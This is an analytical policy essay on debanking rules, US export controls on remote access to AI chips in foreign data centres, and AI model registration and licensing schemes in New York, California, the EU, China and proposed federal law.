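In August 2025, President Trump signed an order directing bank regulators to investigate and prevent such closures, now usually called debanking. The same month, the Small Business Administration told its lenders to stop the practice and report on their compliance, according to ICBA's *OCC Releases Findings on Large Bank Debanking Activities*.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks, then issued a final rule with the FDIC (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 9 June 2026. The rule forbids both agencies to penalise a bank over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will damage the bank's good name. It also forbids them to encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business.

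The agencies argue that staff could not measure reputation risk consistently and that assessing it left room for personal bias. The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it took its other ratings into account. That is a good reason to drop them from financial supervision, and the ban also stops regulators from using reputation to press banks informally, which caused much of the trouble over Choke Point. But the rule binds only the regulators, and banks must still look for financial crime.

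In October 2026 the OCC published its review of nine large banks, based on nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports several cases from the review. PNC refused credit to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights organisation and groups that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from the records. Bank of America tried to win back a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risks had hardly changed.

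The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, called the evidence "irrefutable". The evidence shows that politics influenced some decisions, and the altered records are especially damaging. But the OCC could not say how common the practice was, and not every case ended in a refusal for political reasons. The OCC also accepted that money-laundering rules can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". Outsiders can rarely tell whether the rules were the real reason or a pretext, partly because banks are not allowed to disclose their suspicious activity reports.

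The OCC was carrying out a presidential order. Trump had sued JPMorgan that January, alleging that it closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026) saw political motives in the review. A bank that once closed accounts to please the administration in power may now keep doubtful ones for the same reason.

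Regulators may also change how they penalise banks for weak checks. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals from April and July that would direct banks' effort towards riskier customers and reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures. Banks would have less to fear from an honest mistake about one customer, which should reduce mass refusals. But if supervisors define serious failures too narrowly, banks would have less reason to check at all.

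Criminals also have other ways to move money. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FinCEN dropped proposed rules on cryptocurrency wallets that people hold themselves and on mixers, services that pool many users' coins to hide where they came from. Bitcoin was a poor substitute for cards for counterfeiters, who needed thousands of ordinary shoppers to use it. This is less of a problem for ransomware gangs, because victims who want their files back must pay however the gang demands.

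## Cloud and data centre operators as a control point for AI

A cloud company owns computers in data centres and rents them to customers, who use them over the internet. Many AI developers rent chips for training because they cannot afford to buy them or the law bars them from buying them. Since 2023 researchers and officials have proposed that cloud companies check their customers as banks do. On 19 November 2026 the United States went further and began requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

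Cloud computing is partly a physical chokepoint and partly a legal one. AI chips are close to a physical bottleneck, since Nvidia designs most of them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. But unless the law also restricts renting, a developer in Shanghai who cannot lawfully buy a chip can rent the same chip in Malaysia, with no goods crossing a border for customs officers to inspect.

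The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has required licences to ship advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But it had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside export law, and it repeated that view in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

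### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the data and algorithms that also go into a model. Anyone who obtains a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a chip can be in only one place. Large data centres are hard to hide because of the electricity they use, their owners can shut a user out, and few companies make the chips. Officials can also measure compute:

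$$\text{operations} = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *R* the peak speed of each, *u* the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

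Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which AI projects need attention, based on how much compute is used in training. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds only as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. This modest claim is reasonable because officials can estimate the compute for a training run before the model exists.

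A fixed threshold still goes out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years. A regulator could lower the threshold, but because chips also get faster, the lower threshold would cover more and more ordinary customers.

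### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough compute to train the most advanced models. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would adjust the compute threshold over time. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than limiting chip sales. A cloud company can decide how much compute each customer gets and suspend the service at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip on delivery.

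*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea into four jobs:

- **Secure.** The company protects its data centres, and the models that customers keep there, against theft and attack.
- **Record.** It keeps information about its customers and how much compute they use, which the government can ask for.
- **Verify.** It checks what customers say about their work, for instance that a training run stayed below a threshold.
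- **Enforce.** It refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they already know how much compute each customer has used. Heim and colleagues argue that the companies could also use technical data they already collect to tell large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model, without reading the customer's code or data.

In this respect a cloud company has an easier job than a bank, which has to guess from a pattern of payments whether someone is laundering money. But training a model is normally lawful, so a large bill is not evidence of misconduct. Each company also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. If a customer rents from several companies, someone else, presumably a government office, would have to combine the records.

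### American rules from 2023 to early 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a customer identification rule, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people behind a corporate customer. The rule would also have let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries.

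The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The proposal also had a large gap, since it covered American cloud companies and their resellers but not, for example, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, that announcement made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain chips for their operations outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for these companies wherever they were located, but it did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already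 had.

Meanwhile, the government had relaxed its policy on selling chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter had to certify that its sales of a product to China would be no more than half of its sales to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

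The January policy also included a KYC condition. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. This condition is weak because it relies on a gatekeeper in China. The buyer earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away, and American officials cannot easily inspect its records. The buyer's main risk from poor screening is losing later shipments.

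Congress has also considered controlling remote access directly. Export control law covers goods, software and technology that someone ships or transfers, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend it to the use of controlled chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

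The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attaches its control to the chips, so it applies to both foreign and American data centre operators. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies even if the customer gets access indirectly, for example through a reseller. Officials will consider each application on its merits.

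In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. This makes the rule easier to enforce than the EU's catch-all for unlisted chemicals, which required evidence of a criminal purpose. BIS has to show only what the company knew about where a customer was headquartered and the amount of compute.

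Significant computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition of TPP for a chip is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so their advertised speeds already include the factor of 2. The H100 is advertised at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The table applies the same calculation to other chips.

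| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | About 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 335 |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to access at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", meaning sites with network connections that let them share work and data as one facility. An operator that received its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company, even if it took no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

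Operators already providing this much compute to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions".

The rule does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them a much smaller security risk. The exemption protects a large lawful use, but it depends on how the chips are used. Operators find this harder to check than the location of a customer's headquarters, partly because a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender to training a language model within a week.

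Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries and can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore send chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one if it planned to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese laboratory.

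### How much the threshold covers

The threshold is low compared with the one in the 2023 order. A group of 760 H100s, again running at 40% of peak speed, would take about ten and a half years to do 10²⁶ operations. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place will exceed the threshold.

A laboratory that stayed below the threshold could still have trained a leading open model of late 2024, though more slowly and without the extra compute that developers use for experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. That is 2.7 times the threshold. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. On 760 chips, roughly the threshold, it would have taken about five months. As training methods improve,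 the same number of chips will produce better models.

### Power over a chip that has not moved

BIS now has the power to refuse, which the registers in Mexico and the United States mostly lacked. Its power over chips already abroad is more doubtful. Congress gave BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers. When a Malaysian operator replaces one tenant with another, the rule treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chip stays in the same rack. Hoover's department similarly used a law written for ships to regulate broadcasting, until *Zenith* took away most of its power. Morrison Foerster also says that one could contest some of BIS's statements about whether earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers were legal.

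Congress has exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, so this argument may not be decided until the government penalises someone. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle it. The Act would also help with a gap in the November rule, which arises because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

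### Smuggling and other ways around

Data centre operators are a sensible place to put the control because there are far fewer of them than customers, their buildings are large and fixed, and most of them will want more chips. The five-country requirement adds a check one stage earlier, when the chips leave the manufacturer or distributor.

Smuggled chips avoid both. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-class chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips.

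The estimate relies mostly on data that the firm sells to subscribers, but Nanos and colleagues also cite public trade figures. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Prices are stronger evidence, because shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is normal for a server full of AI chips and far too much for an ordinary one. The trade figures support the claim that diversion is substantial, but they cannot confirm the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

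The rule's coverage has weaknesses that earlier controls also had. A customer can split its rentals among several unconnected operators, as drug producers split purchases among pharmacies. No single operator would see the total, and the rule does not create an office to add up the rentals. Splitting a training run slows it down, because chips at separate sites exchange data more slowly than chips in one building, but researchers are reducing this delay. The provision on linked data centres covers sites that work as one facility. It is less useful against many small rentals for running finished models, because these need to exchange little data with one another.

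Foreign subsidiaries are a smaller problem. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China, and changing a company's parent is harder than removing guarantees from swaps, as banks did. Joint ventures, companies with hidden owners and start-ups that move their headquarters abroad will be harder to classify.

The rule does not cover chips without American technology. Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, though so far these have been slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. The November rule makes it harder for designers in the countries that now need a licence to have advanced chips made in foreign factories as substitutes, but it does not affect chips that China makes with its own equipment.

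### What operators stand to lose

An operator that ignores the rule risks losing access to new Nvidia and AMD chips, a serious loss for a cloud company that has to replace its chips every few years to stay competitive. But the operator loses access only if BIS finds out, whereas a bank that chooses to stay outside a clearing house bears extra costs on every trade.

Suppose an operator earns $40 million from a Chinese tenant and expects to earn $200 million from chips it has yet to buy. If discovery would lead to an export restriction that blocks those purchases, keeping the tenant is still more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. An operator that has filled its only building and plans no more purchases would lose almost nothing from such a restriction. Fines and criminal penalties would have to deter it, and they are harder to impose on a foreign firm with no American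 assets.

Exporters, chip factories and data centres must all investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Nvidia therefore has reason to question data centre operators, who in turn have reason to question their tenants. Neither Nvidia nor the operators have a complete register of owners to consult. The LEI database records many companies' parents, but LEI holders often let their entries lapse, and FinCEN plans to delete the data it holds on the owners of American companies.

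Before the rule, the gatekeepers had little reason to refuse customers, because operators made money from Chinese tenants and Nvidia made money from operators, while any harm to American security fell on other people. The rule gives both more to lose, so they may now refuse too many customers, as banks did with firms that sent money to Somalia. A bank or chip supplier that cannot tell which Malaysian data centres have Chinese tenants may find it cheaper to stop dealing with all of them.

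The exemption for American companies adds to this pressure. They can supply the same five countries without a shipping licence, so their local competitors face most of the delay. The exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it checks customers, although American companies may be better at checking.

### Checking where chips are

Several members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to help with enforcement. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. As introduced in 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this rule and required exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. Congress was still considering the bill at the end of November 2026.

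On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its location software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia will apply the new remote access rules worldwide. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused.

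One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited second-hand by Voltgrid News. Parts of Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor are closer together than that. Older chips do not support the signed reports that Nvidia's tool uses, and a well-equipped smuggler might be able to fake a location.

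Location checks would help against chip smuggling, because inspectors could investigate when a chip that should be in Jakarta stops responding. They do little about remote rental, because a chip in a licensed Malaysian data centre passes the check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The operator's records therefore remain the only practical evidence of who is using it.

### Privacy, cost and lost sales

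Customers have reason to worry about what operators will learn. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to AI developers that they also compete with, and the size and timing of a training run are commercially valuable information. Heim and colleagues reply that checks can be limited to identity, quantity and broad type of work. This is a good answer for the November rule's threshold, since nearly all customers rent far fewer than 760 chips and an operator can count chips without looking at data. It is less convincing for the recommender exemption, where the operator may need to know what a customer's program does.

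The checks also have a fixed cost, which is hardest for small operators to absorb, and foreign customers may choose suppliers with fewer checks. The larger financial objection is lost sales. Patel and colleagues argue that when Chinese laboratories rented American chips abroad, the profits went to American companies, and the United States could monitor the laboratories' work and cut off their access almost immediately. They expect a ban on renting to give China more reason to improve its own chips. They also warn that American start-ups would lose the open models and research that Chinese laboratories produce on rented chips. They would prefer limits like those in the AI Diffusion Rule to a ban.

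Supporters of the rule reply that a rented chip can train a dangerous model just as well as a purchased one. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that China had used the gap for years and that the rule will protect the American lead in AI. BIS names more specific dangers, including cyberattacks and weapons development.

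Two facts weaken the argument about monitoring. The United States had never finished its rule on identifying cloud customers, and many of the data centres belonged to foreign companies, so officials could monitor Chinese laboratories only if an operator or an intelligence agency informed them. A licence could provide much of what Patel and colleagues want. Because BIS considers each application separately, it could approve a Chinese tenant on condition that the operator reports the tenant's use and stops the service on request. The tenant would then remain dependent on BIS, which would give up that leverage by refusing access. If BIS refuses nearly everyone, the objection about lost sales and Chinese chips becomes much stronger, because American firms would lose the business and the government would lose a source of information about Chinese laboratories.

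### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS could decide many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

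These are signs that companies take the threat of exclusion seriously. They also point to over-refusal, since halting shipments to a whole country affects operators with no Chinese customers. Some of the disruption may end once exporters learn how quickly BIS grants licences.

There is less evidence about the laboratories. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that they are under pressure from the rule and from American AI companies, which have begun to restrict the laboratories' access to American models. If the laboratories' releases slow, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed.

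SemiAnalysis expects some laboratories to train models inside China and run them in foreign data centres. Running a finished model for customers is easier to divide among small sites than training is, so that change would make the rule's threshold more important. Operators with large Chinese tenants have until 17 February to obtain a licence or end the service. BIS is accepting comments on the rule, including the threshold, until 19 January.

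## Registration and licensing of AI models

Controls on cloud computing apply when a developer rents chips to train or run a model. A government can also control the model itself when its developer starts to use it, sell access to it or publish it. China has required companies to file public chatbots with the government since 2023, and New York opened a registration portal for the largest developers in November 2026.

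These rules vary in how far they let officials block a model. The mildest require a developer only to notify the government that a model exists. A disclosure register also collects information, such as safety test results, but accepts every complete filing. Some proposals would also penalise customers for buying an unregistered model, so a developer who stayed off the register would lose sales. The strictest rules require a developer to get official approval before release. Under notice or disclosure alone, officials have a list but cannot keep anyone off it, as was the case for Hoover under the Radio Act of 1912.

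### Hadfield's register

In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of AI models that would place a duty on buyers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) justifies the register on the grounds that governments know too little about AI. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but can't as easily test the most advanced models, because they cost tens of millions of dollars to train and their developers keep the methods secret. Leading scientists also disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, so officials cannot simply defer to experts.

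Developers would register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. For each model, they would report how much compute and data they used, how many weights it has, where the data came from, what tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. Models would not have to pass a test to be registered, but a false or incomplete filing would bring a penalty. Only the government would see the filings, as with tax returns, so companies could include trade secrets. Registry staff could then compare developers. If one developer reported a dangerous capability, the staff could ask whether the others had looked for it.

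The original threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not to estimate where danger begins, and expected it to move as models improved.

Commercial buyers would have to confirm that a model was registered or face penalties themselves, as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. The EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule works similarly. The duty would also put pressure on foreign developers, whom regulators may be unable to fine but who still want customers.

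Officials could suspend a registration if they found a serious enough risk, and every commercial customer would then have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Officials would therefore have little power to refuse registration at first but strong power to withdraw it later. The proposal doesn't specify how serious the risk would have to be, and a court would probably want a clearer test. Officials would also hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses depended on, just as the SEC could hardly close the only clearing house for Treasuries.

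Customers' software might have to check the register each time it sends the model a request. A suspension would then take effect almost at once, but a fault at the registry could halt every business that used a registered model. If the software checked once an hour, most short faults would do no harm, but a suspended model could keep running for up to an hour longer. Web browsers faced a similar choice with the certificates that identify websites. Many browsers treated an unanswered check as a pass, because otherwise a fault at the checking service would have blocked ordinary sites.

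It is also difficult to verify which model a developer is using. A developer can route a request to any of several models, and Hadfield notes that outsiders struggle to tell which one answered or whether the developer has changed it since the last test. A dishonest developer could use one model's valid registration for another.

### New York's registration portal

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a register for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the portal opened on 10 November, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

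Under the registration section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no covered company may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the section gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement or cancelling one later. It also puts no duty on customers or app stores.

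The statement also contains almost nothing about AI. It lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. Private companies must name everyone who owns 5% or more, a lower threshold than the 25% in the Corporate Transparency Act. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, which a customer could use to look up a developer but not a particular model.

Officials learn about the models from other documents. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

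The Act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Chip Dispatch links registration to fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act attaches those fines to other failures, such as not publishing a required document, making false statements about risk or not following the company's own framework. The attorney general might argue that the larger fines also apply to a missing registration statement because it is a required document.

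Large developers will probably register, because the form is short and a public dispute with the state would be more trouble than filling it in. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November. A high registration rate would show that companies had filed the form, but not much about whether the Act had made their models safer.

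### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and model reports, but California has no register. A developer there can publish its report and release the model on the same day. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot block a release, and customers have no register to check.

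*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future policy. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and gives officials ways to verify what they say. Collecting evidence is a sensible aim while the risks are uncertain. Officials can do it without the power to refuse permission, but they need to be able to tell a good safety report from a bad one.

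The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach that level, and the Commission publishes a list of these models. Developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft.

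The Commission can't delay a model's release while it considers the notice. Afterwards, the Act lets it demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, so the Commission has much more leverage than New York. But customers don't have to check the list before they use a model.

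### China's filing system

China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release, although they are worded as a simple filing requirement. Under rules from 2022, officials must record a company's algorithm within 30 working days if its paperwork is complete. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have also needed a security assessment. In practice, officials test the model, and the company must wait for them to accept the filing before launching the service.

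The tests cover political content as well as safety. A 2024 standard requires a model to answer at least 90% of questions from a test bank acceptably and to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Hadfield gives the first requirement as an example of traditional command-and-control regulation.

China's 2023 rules on synthetic media also require app stores to confirm that an app that generates such content has completed its security assessment and filing, and to reject or remove apps that break the rules. Apple took more than 100 AI apps off its Chinese store shortly before the country's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. App stores are a good place for this check because a few of them reach most phone users, so a developer they exclude loses a large market.

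The Chinese system regulates AI services offered to the public in China. It generally doesn't cover models that companies use only internally, and a business in California that downloads a Chinese model never deals with it.

| Scheme | Can officials refuse a complete filing? | Can they stop a model later? | Who must check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No | No, only fine the developer | Nobody |
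| California | No register | No, only fine the developer | Nobody |
| European Union | No | Yes | Nobody |
| China | Yes, in practice | Yes | App stores |
| Hadfield's proposal | No | Yes, by suspending registration | Commercial buyers |

### The FRONTIER Act and voluntary review

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress, would create a national register and an emergency power. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, 2026). The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which include much of what California and New York require.

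The duties would increase with a company's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a company would have to register and pay for a yearly audit if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety work continuously.

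Nobody would need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The power resembles Hadfield's off-switch, but it applies to the developer and doesn't require customers to check anything.

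Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would license the verifiers. To give them good incentives, the bill would require a verifier to lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to have been safe enough, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is better than the arrangement Van Loo criticised at Facebook, where the auditor's main threat was to refuse to sign. But the verifier still works for a client that could presumably choose another, and it has a reason to protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, just as banks with similar incentives file too many suspicious activity reports.

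The bill's largest weakness may be that it lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If training methods keep improving at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could soon train a model as capable as one the bill would cover today while staying below the threshold. Officials would need a new Act of Congress to cover that model.

The White House has also been preparing a voluntary review of models before release. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, calls this a reversal of the administration's earlier policy. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote in July that a final version was close, but that it was unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

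A voluntary review can find problems that a developer is willing to fix. If a developer declines, officials have no power over it unless they can punish refusal in some other way, such as by withholding government contracts. The review would then have some of the force of a licence, but without published standards or a right of appeal. The FDIC's list of risky merchants, which it withdrew in 2014, had a similar effect, because banks dropped lawful customers without any official ordering them to.

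### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024. It almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models. Models of this type improve when they have more computing time for each question, which a limit on training compute does not account for.

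Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers use one model to write training data for another, restart failed runs and test techniques that don't work. A law has to specify whether the compute used for each of these counts, and companies near the threshold will prefer a definition that keeps them below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject thresholds based on dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to test for them. Kraakman described the same problem in companies that avoid looking for crimes by their own staff.

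One proposal would cover any company whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, such as $1 billion. Spending is easier to measure than the properties of a model and changes more slowly. A high threshold would exempt start-ups. Regulators could examine how a covered company screens its staff, protects its secrets and uses its models internally.

This argument is strong for large developers that keep control of their models, but weaker for a company that builds a capable model cheaply, because such a company might never reach the spending limit. New York and the FRONTIER Act combine the two approaches by covering only large companies with large models. That spares small businesses, but a developer can avoid the rules by staying below either limit.

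### Downloadable models

Most of these designs assume that the developer keeps the model and sells access to it. Open-weight models are the main way to bypass any register of models. A customer who runs one sends no request to an outside service that could check the register, and suspending the registration doesn't delete existing copies.

Running a large model doesn't take much hardware. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the model. Eight chips are about 1% of the number that triggers the American rule on remote access, so a cloud company would have no reason under that rule to ask what the customer was running.

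Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model it downloads for internal use, and says open models fall outside the proposal for now because they are "considerably smaller than GPT4". That is out of date, at least when measured by training compute, as most laws do. Meta reported training its open model Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By late 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading closed ones.

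A threshold fixed just above GPT-4 would cover some open models today. A threshold that rose with the leading models would continue to exclude most open models, even though they could soon match what earlier leading models could do. If officials suspended a closed model because it could help someone make a weapon, an open model with the same ability might appear within a year and fall below the raised threshold.

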